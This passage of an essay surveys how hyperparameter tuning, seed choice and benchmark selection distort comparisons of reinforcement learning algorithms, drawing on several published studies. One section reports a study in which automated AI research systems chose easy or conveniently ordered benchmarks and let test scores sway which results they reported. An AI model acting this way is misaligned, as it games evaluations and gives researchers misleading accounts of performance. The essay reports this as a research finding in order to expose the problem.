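The clearest results are for advantage normalization. PPO learns from estimates of an action's "advantage", which is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. Three of the variants rescale these estimates, and all three raised both the per-environment tuned score and the sensitivity. The most widely used one, which standardizes the estimates within each small batch of data, raised the score more than the sensitivity. The other two, which come from the work on DreamerV3 and divide the estimates by the recent spread of returns, raised the sensitivity more than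 the score.

The cross-environment tuned score is the per-environment tuned score minus the sensitivity, so it falls when sensitivity rises by more than the per-environment tuned score. PPO with either of the DreamerV3 techniques therefore did better than plain PPO when tuned for each robot, but worse when it had to use one setting for all five. One team could correctly report an improvement from the same 4.3 million runs in which another correctly reported a decline, depending on which score each used.

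A third DreamerV3 technique, the symlog function for compressing large numbers, did worse still. Applying it to the values PPO learns to predict lowered the per-environment tuned score and may have slightly raised the sensitivity. Adkins and colleagues caution that the rewards in their five environments may not vary enough in size for symlog to help. This isn't obviously the explanation, because returns on Halfcheetah were already about 70 times those on Swimmer. But Atari and Minecraft would be a fairer test, since Hafner and colleagues designed symlog for very mixed domains.

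An earlier study suggests the opposite on Atari. According to Adkins and colleagues, Sullivan and colleagues (2023) also applied DreamerV3's techniques to PPO and found symlog especially helpful on Atari games when they turned off reward clipping. However, they did no hyperparameter tuning for their variants, so they compared them at only one setting each, and Adkins and colleagues found that tuning significantly affected which variant came out ahead. The two studies also used different environments, so it's hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from tuning.

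These results don't show that DreamerV3 itself is sensitive to its settings, because its techniques may work better together, or with a world model, than they do one at a time in PPO. The sweep is stronger evidence against the more general assumption that a technique intended to reduce tuning will reduce it. It is also a little alarming that sensitivity was significant even across five environments that are all simulated robots learning to move, since a claim about "diverse domains" covers a much wider range. The pattern mostly held when Adkins and colleagues left out each environment in turn.

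The way Adkins and colleagues handled failed runs makes PPO look more dependable than a user would find it. Some settings near the edges of the grid made training break down entirely. The researchers dropped any setting that did this in more than 10% of runs. For the rest, they averaged only the runs that didn't break down, so a setting that fails in one run out of twelve is scored as though it never fails.

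### How many hyperparameters need attention

Adkins and colleagues count 16 hyperparameters in the original DQN and 41 in DreamerV3. Their count is broader than DreamerV3's own table, which has 25 entries. Nobody could sweep all 41 together, since trying five values for each would produce more than 10²⁸ combinations. The number of hyperparameters a user has to adjust therefore matters a good deal.

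Their second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality, is the smallest number of hyperparameters that someone has to tune for each environment, with the rest left at the best shared setting, to reach 95% of the per-environment tuned score.

In the example with two environments, 95% of 0.85 is about 0.81. Switching from C to A in Environment 1 raises the average only to 0.80, so the user also needs to switch to B in Environment 2. If A and B differ from C only in the learning rate, the dimensionality is 1. If A has a different learning rate from C and B has a different exploration bonus, the dimensionality is 2. The sensitivity is 0.15 in both cases, but with five values to try for each hyperparameter, a new user needs 5 trials in the first case and 25 in the second.

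When Adkins and colleagues tuned PPO variants, the score levelled off for some after three of the four hyperparameters were tuned, but for others it kept rising almost in proportion to the number tuned. The most useful hyperparameter to tune also differed between variants. For plain PPO it was λ, but when advantages were rescaled as in DreamerV3, it was the learning rate of the network that predicts returns. Experience tuning an algorithm may therefore be a poor guide to tuning even a close variant of it.

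### Requiring one setting everywhere

If per-environment tuning flatters an algorithm, one remedy is to forbid it. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a procedure with four steps. (Most of the group also wrote the guide to reinforcement learning experiments with the maze and the rats.)

1. Run every setting a few times in every environment.
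2. Convert each result to the share of all results in that environment that it beats.
3. Choose the one setting with the highest average over the environments.
4. Run that setting again many times in every environment, and report the new runs.

The last step removes the advantage of lucky seeds. The procedure uses the same environments throughout, so the resulting score is tuned across those environments and not measured on held-out ones.

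Patterson and colleagues tested four algorithms, two of which use neural networks, on six small environments. They tuned each algorithm separately for each environment, then with one setting for all six. One of the neural network algorithms, DeepQ, is DQN with a different formula for measuring its errors. It looked reliable when tuned separately for each environment. With the best single setting for all six, it did well in four but worse than an agent acting at random in Lunar Lander and Cliff World, where the agent has to walk past a drop. The ranking of the four algorithms was the same under both kinds of tuning, so the ranking alone would not have shown this failure.

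Using one setting across all environments lowered every algorithm's score substantially on average, and the size of the drop varied a lot. In some of Patterson and colleagues' simulated experiments, the drop was almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that none of the five algorithms they tested (the fifth was a robot-control method) performed well with a single setting.

They also worked out how often ordinary per-environment tuning gets the ranking wrong. They ran every algorithm 250 times with every setting in every environment and treated the resulting order as the truth. Then they simulated 10,000 papers by drawing much smaller samples from the same data, tuning each algorithm on the sample and ranking the four. These are the shares of simulated papers that reported a wrong order:

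| Environment | 3 runs per setting | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even with thirty runs per setting, far more than most papers use, more than a fifth of the simulated papers ranked the algorithms in the wrong order on Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum. Part of the reason is that each algorithm had 48 or 72 settings to choose from, and reporting the best of many noisy results overstates performance. The distribution of results makes the problem worse. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, DQN with default settings ended near a return of 20 in roughly 70% of runs and near 250 in the other 30%, so an average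 of three runs is a very unreliable measure of its performance.

With one shared setting, all 10,000 simulated papers got the overall order right, using only three tuning runs per setting in each environment. Each setting's average draws on 18 runs across six environments instead of three runs in one, and the chosen setting is then run 250 more times in each environment. This took about 1,760 hours of computing, compared with about 2,210 for per-environment tuning with ten runs. The comparison slightly favors the new procedure, because an overall order is easier to get right than an order within one environment. Patterson and colleagues accept that their method is somewhat less reliable on individual environments.

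The procedure was then used to test whether a robot-control algorithm called DDPG explores better when its random movements are correlated over time, which researchers had argued about for years. With the same setting in all 28 environments, correlated movements did better in only 10, and there was no meaningful difference overall.

### How hard the researchers searched

Two teams can both tune an algorithm for each environment and still get quite different results if one tries 5 settings and the other tries 200. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, a common approach where trial and error is slow or dangerous. They trained 162,864 policies (rules for choosing actions) with ten algorithms on 114 datasets,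 half from Atari and half from robot control and navigation. For most combinations of algorithm and dataset, they tried 200 settings.

To compare their tuning with what users get from published papers, they also ran five of the algorithms using the original code and the hyperparameters published for the most similar dataset. Their tuned versions did much better across the 49 datasets compared. The ranking also changed, and an algorithm called IQL overtook one called BCQ. The simplest method, which imitates the recorded actions, often ranks near the bottom of earlier leaderboards. After tuning, it ranked around the middle on robot control, and a version that imitates only the higher-scoring recordings came first on Atari.

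Omi and colleagues then compared the effects of settings and seeds. Results varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Some of this comes from settings so poor that no one would publish them, and the figure falls to 83% without outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, the choice of setting mattered about as much as the seed. So a paper that runs many seeds of a badly tuned baseline can report a precise score that understates what the baseline can do, but once a team has tuned competently, seeds deserve as much attention as further tuning.

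On robot control, the first 25 to 50 settings gave most of the improvement that all 200 did, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to stabilize. So a team could find a good setting for its own method fairly quickly and still be wrong about whether it beats the others. On Atari, the ranking became fairly stable within 10 to 25 settings, while the best scores kept rising slowly.

Omi and colleagues obtained these tuned scores by running each policy for 100 episodes in the simulator, but someone learning from recorded data may have no way to test policies like this. Where a bad policy could damage equipment or hurt somebody, nobody can try 50 policies to see which works, so scores in practice will be lower.

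Tuning can also overfit settings to particular random seeds. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) used automatic tuning programs to find settings, then tested the best ones on new seeds. On Acrobot, the score is roughly the number of steps the agent needs, so lower is better. One program found PPO settings that scored 71 on the tuning seed and 341 on new seeds, while random search found settings that scored 78 and 137. Tuning on three seeds instead of one nearly closed the gap for random search, with scores of 88 on the tuning seeds and 99 on new ones, but not for the first program, whose settings scored 76 and 381. Tuning on five or ten seeds often made results worse because it made the search harder.

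Those are small tuning budgets, and a patient team would do better. Eimer and colleagues point out that researchers rarely disclose which seeds they tuned on. If researchers report their new method on the tuning seeds and the baselines on fresh ones, the new method has an advantage that readers can't detect. Eimer and colleagues recommend reporting both sets of seeds and the procedure for choosing the settings. They also found that a large tuning budget isn't always necessary. The published settings for one algorithm, IDAAC, had taken 810 training runs to find, and the best automatic program generally matched or beat them with 64.

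### Whether good settings carry over

A fixed-configuration claim gives people a reason to reuse the published settings elsewhere. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, used about 108,000 training runs on 26 Atari games to test how well that works. They took two agents descended from DQN, tried several values of each hyperparameter, and ranked the values from best to worst. Then they measured how much the rankings changed when they changed the agent, the amount of training or the game.

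Good hyperparameter values mostly carried over from one agent to the other, but mostly not from a training budget of 100,000 steps to one of 40 million frames (about 10 million steps). They carried over least well between games. The ranking of batch sizes (the number of remembered steps in each update) on the game Kangaroo was nearly the reverse of the ranking on Gopher. One of the hyperparameters that most needed retuning for longer training was a tiny constant in the optimizer that mainly exists to prevent numerical errors and that few people would think to check.

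Researchers have already drawn a wrong conclusion once by overlooking the effect of the training budget. As Obando-Ceron and colleagues recount, researchers introduced the SimPLe algorithm in 2019 and showed that with only 100,000 training steps it beat Rainbow, then a leading successor to DQN. Another group retuned Rainbow for the short budget, changing nothing else, and it beat SimPLe.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that a single set of hyperparameters will never be enough for strong performance in every environment. They studied two closely related agents, and their rankings of hyperparameter values don't measure how much a poor choice lowers the score. A value might drop from first place to fourth and lose only a few points, although their method treats values with overlapping results as tied. DreamerV3's settings did well on a much wider range of tasks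 than the study's 26 Atari games, even if they were surely not the best for each one.

Patterson and colleagues tested the practice of tuning on a few environments and then reporting results on the whole set, which comes closer to measuring a held-out score. They simulated 10,000 such studies, each time tuning on two of their six environments, picked at random, and evaluating the chosen setting on all six. With three runs per setting, only about 40% of the simulated studies ranked the four algorithms correctly. The 95% interval for DQN's score on Lunar Lander ran from 0.05 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tuning on four of the six environments worked better but still couldn't separate the top two algorithms.

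Mnih and colleagues followed the same practice with DQN, and their settings held up fairly well on the 44 Atari games they hadn't used for tuning. The environments probably explain the difference. Atari games share a screen format and a controller, and Mnih and colleagues clipped the rewards in every game to the same size. The six small environments have less in common, and Patterson and colleagues chose them to bring out differences between algorithms.

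The best estimate of what reused settings cost comes from Omi and colleagues. For each of six algorithms, they took the top 10% of settings in every environment, pooled them, and used the median value of each hyperparameter as a new default. They then tried these defaults on 25 environments that had played no part in deriving them. On their scale, 0 is a random policy and 1 is the average performance in the recorded data, and they average the middle half of the scores so that extreme results don't dominate:

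| Where the setting came from | Score on the 25 environments |
|---|---|
| Default in a popular software library | 0.47 |
| Median of good settings from other environments | 0.70 |
| Tuning on the environment itself | 0.93 |

The new defaults thus gave about half the benefit of full tuning without a single trial in the new environment. Someone who reused them would get the held-out score of 0.70 instead of the per-environment tuned score of 0.93, a loss of about a quarter. Someone who kept the library's defaults would lose about half. The cross-environment tuned score would presumably fall between 0.70 and 0.93, but Omi and colleagues don't give it.

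The estimate of a quarter may be a little optimistic. Elsewhere in the paper, Omi and colleagues count each robot dataset as a separate environment, and many of these datasets come in sets of two or three that use the same robot. Some of the 25 environments may therefore closely resemble ones that supplied the defaults. The score for full tuning is also somewhat low because it averages the best quarter of settings instead of using only the best one.

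Still, half the benefit is more than one would expect from the Atari results of Obando-Ceron and colleagues. Both findings can hold if a hyperparameter's best value varies a lot between environments but the ranges of good values are wide and overlap. When Omi and colleagues checked this directly, between 61% and 83% of the transferred values, depending on the algorithm, fell within the range of good values for a held-out environment, compared with 33% to 63% for the library's defaults. The most important hyperparameter did change between environments. On robot control, the top three typically accounted for more than half of the measurable influence on the score, but which three they were often depended on the environment. Eimer and colleagues found much the same with agents that learn by trial and error.

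### How the design of a sweep changes the answer

The share of a score attributed to tuning can also depend on the choices researchers make when they run a sweep. The example with settings A, B and C shows how much.

Suppose the researchers had used a coarser grid and never tried C. The per-environment tuned score would still be 0.85, but the best shared setting would average only 0.60, so the sensitivity would rise from 0.15 to 0.25. With a finer grid, they might have found a setting D that scores 0.85 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. The sensitivity would then be 0.025, even though the algorithm is the same in all three cases. Real grids are often coarse. In the PPO sweep, for example, neighbouring learning rates differed by a factor of ten.

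A sweep also doesn't measure the effect of any hyperparameter that the researchers kept constant. Adkins and colleagues varied 4 of the 24 hyperparameters they count in PPO. Adding a fifth could raise the sensitivity if its best value depends on the environment, or lower it if the right value makes the other four matter less. The calculation also excludes choices outside the hyperparameter table, such as the faster block breaking in DreamerV3's version of Minecraft.

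The conversion of raw scores matters because it depends on everything else in the study. Suppose the researchers add another algorithm that scores so poorly in Environment 2 that it lowers the bottom of the scale there and doubles the scale's length. The scores of A, B and C in that environment change from 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.65, 0.9 and 0.85. The sensitivity falls to 0.125, and A now averages 0.775, the same as C. C is therefore no longer the clear choice, even though the algorithm under study hasn't changed.

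Finally, the sensitivity depends on which environments are included. If the researchers add a third in which all three settings score 0.9, the sensitivity drops from 0.15 to 0.10. Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this to make an algorithm look robust, although their way of rescaling scores would partly counteract it. For the same reason, if one paper reports a sensitivity of 0.10 and another reports 0.15, readers can't tell which algorithm is easier to tune. The measure is useful for comparing algorithms within a single study that uses the same grid, scale and environments for all of them. Omi and colleagues found that the choice of environments could also change which algorithm won.

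### Tuning on the first part of a lifetime

In all the sweeps so far, researchers could train an agent from start to finish, look at the result, and begin again with other settings. Someone who installs an agent to run a water treatment plant for years can't do that. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test closer to this situation. Researchers may use only the first k percent of an agent's lifetime for tuning. They must then fix the hyperparameters while the agent keeps learning for the rest of its lifetime.

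Mesbahi and colleagues tried this with DQN on two tasks that lasted 10 million steps. They set k to 1%, so tuning covered the first 100,000 steps. In one task, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling objects, and two parts of what it sees swap places every 10,000 steps. The other is a version of the pole-balancing task that never resets and never changes. In both, the agent learned quickly and then got much worse. They tried three rules for picking the winning setting, such as choosing the one with the best result on its worst seed, but none prevented the collapse. The collapse also happened in the task that never changes, which suggests that the settings were at fault, and not just later changes in the task.

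Performance improved as Mesbahi and colleagues allowed more of the agent's lifetime for tuning, and the chosen settings help explain why. On the catching task, tuning on 1% of the lifetime favoured a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on all of it favoured 0.0001. On pole balancing, short tuning led to a tenth as much random exploration. Short trials favour the settings that make an agent learn fastest, and these tend to be unstable over a long run. Mesbahi and colleagues saw the same problem when they tuned SAC, a robot-control algorithm, on the first 1% of a task that switches from walking to running halfway through. The tuned version beat the default settings early on but then learned almost nothing about running.

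Tuning on one percent of the lifetime is a harsh limit, meant for comparing algorithms, not as advice on how to tune. It separated algorithms that look similar under ordinary tuning. Several existing techniques for keeping a network able to learn, such as penalizing weights that drift far from their starting values, made DQN perform much better. But these techniques didn't work equally well everywhere. Layer normalization was consistently good on pole balancing. In a larger grid world where the rewards keep changing, with 20% of the lifetime for tuning, it did worse than the other techniques and at times worse than DQN alone.

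## Choosing the environments: how the test suite decides the winner

Even when researchers tune every method equally well, the ranking depends on which environments they test. If every method already has scores on a large suite, they can measure this effect without any new training. They draw many smaller suites at random from the large suite, rank the methods on each, and count how often the ranking differs from the full-suite ranking. Each smaller suite represents a set of environments that another paper could have chosen to compare the same methods.

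### Two thousand suites of each size

Omi and colleagues did this with scores from their large tuning study, using ten algorithms and 57 sets of recorded behaviour from simulated robots and mazes. Each test item was a pair, made up of an environment and one dataset recorded in it. The winner on the full suite was ACT, an algorithm that predicts short sequences of actions instead of one action at a time. They then drew 2,000 random suites at each of four sizes:

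| Pairs in the suite | Suites with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

At 25 pairs the share was about 10%. These sizes are realistic, since the paper that introduced Decision Transformer, one of the ten algorithms, tested it on 12 such pairs.

Omi and colleagues ranked the algorithms by two measures, the average of the middle half of the scores and the average shortfall from the recorded behaviour. They counted a suite only if an algorithm other than ACT came first on both measures. Using just one measure would put an algorithm other than ACT first in at least as many suites.

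The percentages also only measure agreement with this collection of 57 pairs. A suite of 20 contains more than a third of them, so it is partly being compared with itself, and the error rate for robot tasks in general is probably higher. However, the strongest algorithms had similar overall scores, so a "wrong" winner was often nearly as good on average.

In another experiment, Omi and colleagues set aside one family of environments at a time and picked the three algorithms with the best average on the rest. The best algorithm for a set-aside dataset was among those three only 47.4% of the time, compared with 30% if three of the ten were picked at random. But the best of the three fell short of the true best by only 0.091 on average, on the scale where the recorded behaviour scores 1. So the overall ranking was a fairly good guide to which algorithms would do well in a new environment, though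 a poor one for finding the best.

### When the new environments are of a different kind

Random suites mix all the kinds of task in the collection. A new domain may be unlike most of them, so Omi and colleagues also compared rankings between groups of datasets from different sources. Trained agents produced 32 of the 57 datasets, scripted controllers 8, people 7, a combination of trained agents and planning programs 6, and programs that imitate recorded behaviour 4.

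They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. To calculate it, take every possible pair of algorithms and check whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Ten algorithms make 45 pairs.

Between sources, τ averaged 0.173 or 0.164, depending on how the scores were averaged. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.17 means that two rankings put about 58% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. ACT led on the human data, Decision Transformer on the data from imitators, and BCQ on the scripted data.

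Small groups give noisy rankings whatever they contain. Omi and colleagues therefore made random groups of the same sizes, whose rankings agreed with each other at a τ of about 0.26. Most of the disagreement between sources would have appeared even if the source made no difference. The source may not explain all of the remaining gap either, because all the datasets about walking and running robots came from trained agents. Which explanation is right hardly matters for a generality claim, because in either case a ranking from one kind of problem was a worse guide to another kind than the random groups would suggest.

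### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, had already described this problem across several fields. They argued that a method can look superior because it happens to suit the tasks researchers have adopted as standard. In one example, they used SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, and ranked about 55 models on each of the 70 possible suites of four tasks. Six models came first on at least one suite. The other models, about 50 of them, never came first, so the choice of suite only decided which of a few strong models won.

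The choice of tasks also affected the winner on other benchmarks. A collection of 19 image tasks had three different winners, one for ordinary photographs, one for specialist images such as medical scans, and one for tasks about the structure of a scene. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that handle long inputs, leaving out a single task changed the winner in two of the four cases that Dehghani and colleagues list.

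If everyone has to use the same suite, no team can choose tasks that favor its own method, but the suite itself may still favor one type of method. Dehghani and colleagues point out that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, require a model to compare two or more pieces of text, which suits some designs better than others.

Oh (2026) argues in *Position* that adding more tasks often doesn't solve this. Oh compared pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards and applied three tests to each pair. The model with the better average had to win on more than 60% of the tasks, have a lead that was more than negligible compared with how much the gap varied between tasks, and stay ahead even after losing up to a fifth of the tasks, chosen as the ones that helped it most. Just over half of the comparisons failed at least one test. The share ranged from 39% on MMLU, a 57-subject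 exam for language models, to 75% on a time-series leaderboard that scores squared errors. It was 62% for the same forecasting models and datasets when scored on absolute errors.

On MMLU, Oh found about the same failure rate with 7 subjects as with all 57. Oh measured how uneven a model's lead is, which doesn't change when more tasks of the same sort are added. A model that tends to win 55% of subjects will win about 55% of them however many there are, so it will keep failing the 60% test. This is consistent with Omi and colleagues' finding that larger suites were more reliable, because they measured how often a small suite produces a different winner, which becomes rarer as the suite grows.

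Varied tasks can also make a benchmark's rankings less stable. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* reports that the more the ranking of models differs from task to task, the more the overall result can change when irrelevant changes are made to the benchmark. A generality claim still needs varied tasks, because a suite of near-copies can give a very stable ranking that is little use for predicting performance elsewhere.

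### Choosing before and after seeing the results

The suites discussed so far were chosen at random, so a misleading result was bad luck. The problem is much bigger when a team chooses or trims its suite after seeing scores, and the figures from Omi and colleagues indicate roughly how much.

A random suite of 10 pairs had a 24.7% chance of naming a different winner. Suppose a team draws ten such suites and may report whichever it likes. The chance that at least one of them has a different winner is

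1 − (1 − 0.247)¹⁰ ≈ 94%

With 20 pairs per suite, the same calculation gives 81%. Doubling the size of the suite therefore cuts the risk from bad luck by more than a third, but the risk from selection by only about a seventh. Researchers could also try more than ten suites, since there are roughly 700 billion ways to choose 12 pairs out of 57.

A team usually wants one particular method to win, which is harder to arrange. But if that method comes first on 1% of random suites, a team that checks 500 of them has a 99% chance of finding one. The search needs no new training runs because the scores already exist. Omi and colleagues searched their own 8,000 random suites and found a 12-pair suite that put ACT clearly first, a 10-pair suite that did the same for Decision Transformer, and a 12-pair suite that did so for BCQ.

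Combining several independent papers reduces the effect of bad luck in the choice of environments, because luck favors different methods in different papers. It doesn't correct for selection, which favors each paper's own method.

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 standard datasets and looked for the subsets that made each method look best. With three datasets, 54% of the methods could come first and 92% could make the top three. With four, the figures were 46% and 77%. Papers in this field typically use three to six datasets, and even with six, 77% of the methods could still reach the top three. Roque and colleagues estimate that going from three datasets to six reduces the risk of naming the wrong best method by about 40%. These figures show how much an author could change the rankings by choosing datasets,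 not how often authors do so.

A poor method can win if the datasets are chosen to suit it. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) includes a mock results section, with accurate numbers, in which a method called FQT beats a standard baseline on all 20 datasets reported. FQT is the baseline with the first quarter of every time series deleted. On the full archive of 85 datasets, it reduced the error rate by at least one percentage point on only 19. On one dataset of medical images, its error rate was 23 points higher than the baseline's.

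Dau and colleagues quote papers that used 11, 22 or 48 of the archive's datasets without giving a reason. They don't accuse anyone of cherry-picking, and they stress that outsiders can't tell whether a team chose its datasets before or after seeing the results. For some years, people could get access to the archive only if they informally promised to test on every dataset. Some of them still reported results on only a subset.

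Researchers are probably more likely to end up with a flattering suite by dropping environments than by searching through hundreds of suites. For example, a team might run 20 environments, find that its method does badly on four, and then notice that those four have odd rewards or an outdated simulator. Each exclusion may be defensible. But if the team would have kept those four after a good result, it has chosen its environments based on the results, like the psychologists who decide which reaction times to drop after looking at the data.

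### Part of the Atari suite

Many papers report results on only some of the 57 Atari games. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) notes that the first DQN paper used seven games and that A3C, a well-known successor, used five of those. Other papers chose three to ten games, often ones that are hard to explore.

Aitchison and colleagues measured how well such subsets predict an algorithm's median score on the whole suite. Using published results for 62 algorithms, they found the best way to weight the games in each subset. Even with these weights, predictions from the seven DQN games were off by about 39%, compared with 27% for a single game, Name This Game, and about 10% for the best five games. One reason is that some games barely separate the algorithms. In Pong, for example, most of them reach the low maximum score.

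This shows that seven games can be a worse sample than one, though nothing here suggests that the DQN researchers chose games that flattered their method. In the full suite, many of the 57 games are so alike that their scores amount to fewer than 57 separate tests. Scores on Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, which have very similar rules, are almost perfectly correlated. Aitchison and colleagues could explain 80% of the variation in scores across the whole suite with ten games. But their five-game subset predicted scores on the hard-exploration games poorly, so a method could do well on that subset and still fail on a whole class of problems.

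The comparison between SimPLe and the retuned Rainbow shows how much the choice of games can affect which method wins. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) tested SimPLe on 26 games. Using improved results for SimPLe, they counted 13 games where it did better and 13 where the retuned Rainbow did. An author who reported only 13 of these games could have shown either method winning all of them. Later papers on short training mostly kept the same 26 games. Those games may still be unrepresentative, but the later authors couldn't have picked them to suit their own results.

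Researchers may also drop a task because earlier papers give no score to compare with. *Atari-5* leaves out the game Surround for this reason, since fewer than 40 of the 62 algorithms had a result for it. This practice is often neutral, but scores may be missing because methods failed. Dehghani and colleagues say that researchers sometimes leave out unsuccessful experiments to avoid negative reviews. If an early team does this and later teams keep only the tasks with published baselines, they drop the difficult task without thinking of it as selection.

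How much an exclusion matters depends on the claim. Omi and colleagues left out environments that every algorithm they tested solved easily. This can hardly change which algorithm comes first, because they all do about equally well on those environments. It would matter for a claim about the share of tasks an algorithm can do, because leaving out easy tasks makes that share look lower.

### How automated researchers chose

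It is hard to study how people choose benchmarks, because nobody records the options they considered. AI systems that carry out research are easier to observe. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which use language models to plan experiments, write code and draft papers.

Each system had to choose 4 of 20 benchmarks for its study. All 20 were versions of an invented puzzle about whether a string of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, so neither system could know from its training data which ones were popular. The experimenters had built the benchmarks in order of difficulty, but hid the order by giving each one a random name and shuffling the list for every run. The systems still saw the best previous score on each benchmark, which was higher for the easier ones.

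Agent Laboratory chose benchmarks in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. Random selection would pick those four about once in 4,845 tries. Even without the previous scores, it took the first four in 79.6% of runs. Luo and colleagues had shuffled the list, so this pattern didn't favor easy benchmarks. On a real list, which might be ordered from most to least popular, the same pattern would give every study the same bias.

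The AI Scientist v2 named its benchmarks in only about a third of its research plans. The share of its choices that came from the easiest of five difficulty levels rose from 18.0% when it couldn't see previous scores, close to the 20% expected by chance, to 47.1% when it could. It made these choices before running any experiments, so choosing in advance doesn't guarantee a fair suite. It's unclear how much this preference would have helped the system, because easy benchmarks produce higher scores but a high previous score is also harder to beat.

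In a separate test of selection after seeing results, Luo and colleagues had each system pick the best of five candidate projects instead of choosing benchmarks. Normally the candidate that did best in training and validation also had the best test score, but in some trials the experimenters reversed the test scores. The AI Scientist v2 then chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, up from zero. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems let test scores influence what they would report, so those scores no longer gave a fair estimate of performance on new data.

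The experimenters also asked a language model to look for poor benchmark selection in the finished projects. Given only the papers, it was right 57.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With the logs and code, it was right 72.5% of the time, but it still wrongly flagged 42% of the sound projects. The two research systems ran on language models that are now out of date, so systems built on current models may not behave in exactly the same way. Poor selection is probably still hard to spot from a paper alone, whether an AI system or a person wrote it.

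### When a tailored suite can support a general claim

Researchers can fairly argue that they should be able to choose tasks that suit their method. No one expects an algorithm for long-term planning to do well on games that test only reflexes, and a slow algorithm may take too long to run on everything. Dau and colleagues praise a paper by Hills and colleagues for explaining that it used 17 datasets with relatively few cases because its algorithm was slow. Oh likewise accepts tests on two or three datasets, as long as the claim is equally narrow.

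This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it limits what the authors can claim.

 

A tailored suite can support a claim of generality within a class of tasks if readers can tell which tasks belong to the class without running the method. "Datasets with few cases" qualifies because people with a new dataset can count its cases to see whether the result applies. "Problems where planning helps" doesn't qualify if the only way to identify such problems is to try the planner. The authors also need to report every task they ran that fits the description, including the failures. Fixing the description before the first run makes the claim more believable, but the class can still be easy.

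A claim that a method works across domains in general needs a test suite that its developers didn't tailor to it, such as one chosen by someone else. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) sets out a contest for general-purpose training methods in which every task counts towards the final score, so entrants can't leave out tasks on which their methods do badly. The organizers intend the score to estimate how a method would do on unknown tasks, but its accuracy depends on how closely those tasks resemble the ones in the contest.

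Authors can still show a particular strength alongside a broader test. Aitchison and colleagues suggest using a standard set of games to measure general ability and reporting results on hard-exploration games separately, as evidence of skill at exploration.

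## Re-running published methods: seeds, code and fair baselines

Even a well-chosen set of environments can show only that a method won, not why. To find out why, researchers can re-run the method and change one thing. If they change only the seed, any difference in the score is due to chance. If they keep the algorithm but use someone else's code, the difference comes from the implementation. They can also give the older methods the same tuning and equipment as the new one, so that any remaining lead is a fairer measure of what the new idea adds.

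Most re-runs use the original environments, so they don't produce held-out scores. But a forecaster who knows what caused a score can more easily judge whether the same cause will be present in a new domain.

### The same code with different seeds

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed early on how much chance can affect results. They trained TRPO, a robot-control algorithm, ten times with identical hyperparameters on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and split the runs at random into two groups of five. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test of the difference gave p = 0.0016.

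Two random groups of five runs from a single algorithm should differ that much only about once in 600 splits, so this gap was unusually large. Some papers of the time made the problem worse by selecting runs, and Henderson and colleagues list two that averaged only their best two, three or five runs.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how much results ordinarily vary by chance. They trained five algorithms that research groups had compared on the short-budget Atari benchmark of 26 games, running each one 100 times on every game. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets of these runs to see what a paper with only that many runs would have reported. The original papers had used 5, 10 or 20 runs.

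Some published median scores were far above or below what the algorithm gets on average. DER may be a better algorithm than OTR, for example, although the published scores rank OTR higher. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a dependable median on this benchmark takes 50 to 100 runs, which is more than most groups can manage.

Medians from few runs are also biased, because noise changes which games fall in the middle. For SPR, the newest of the five algorithms, the expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, more than a third of its 0.08 improvement over a rival.

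Agarwal and colleagues recommend pooling the scores from every run on every task and taking the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average of the middle half of the scores. Omi and colleagues also used the IQM. Suppose the pooled scores, on a scale where 1 is human level, are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 50. The mean is about 6.7, and nearly all of it comes from the score of 50. The median is 0.45. The IQM is the average of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, which is 0.5. A score of 50 is realistic, since DreamerV2 scored higher than that on the Atari game *James Bond*.

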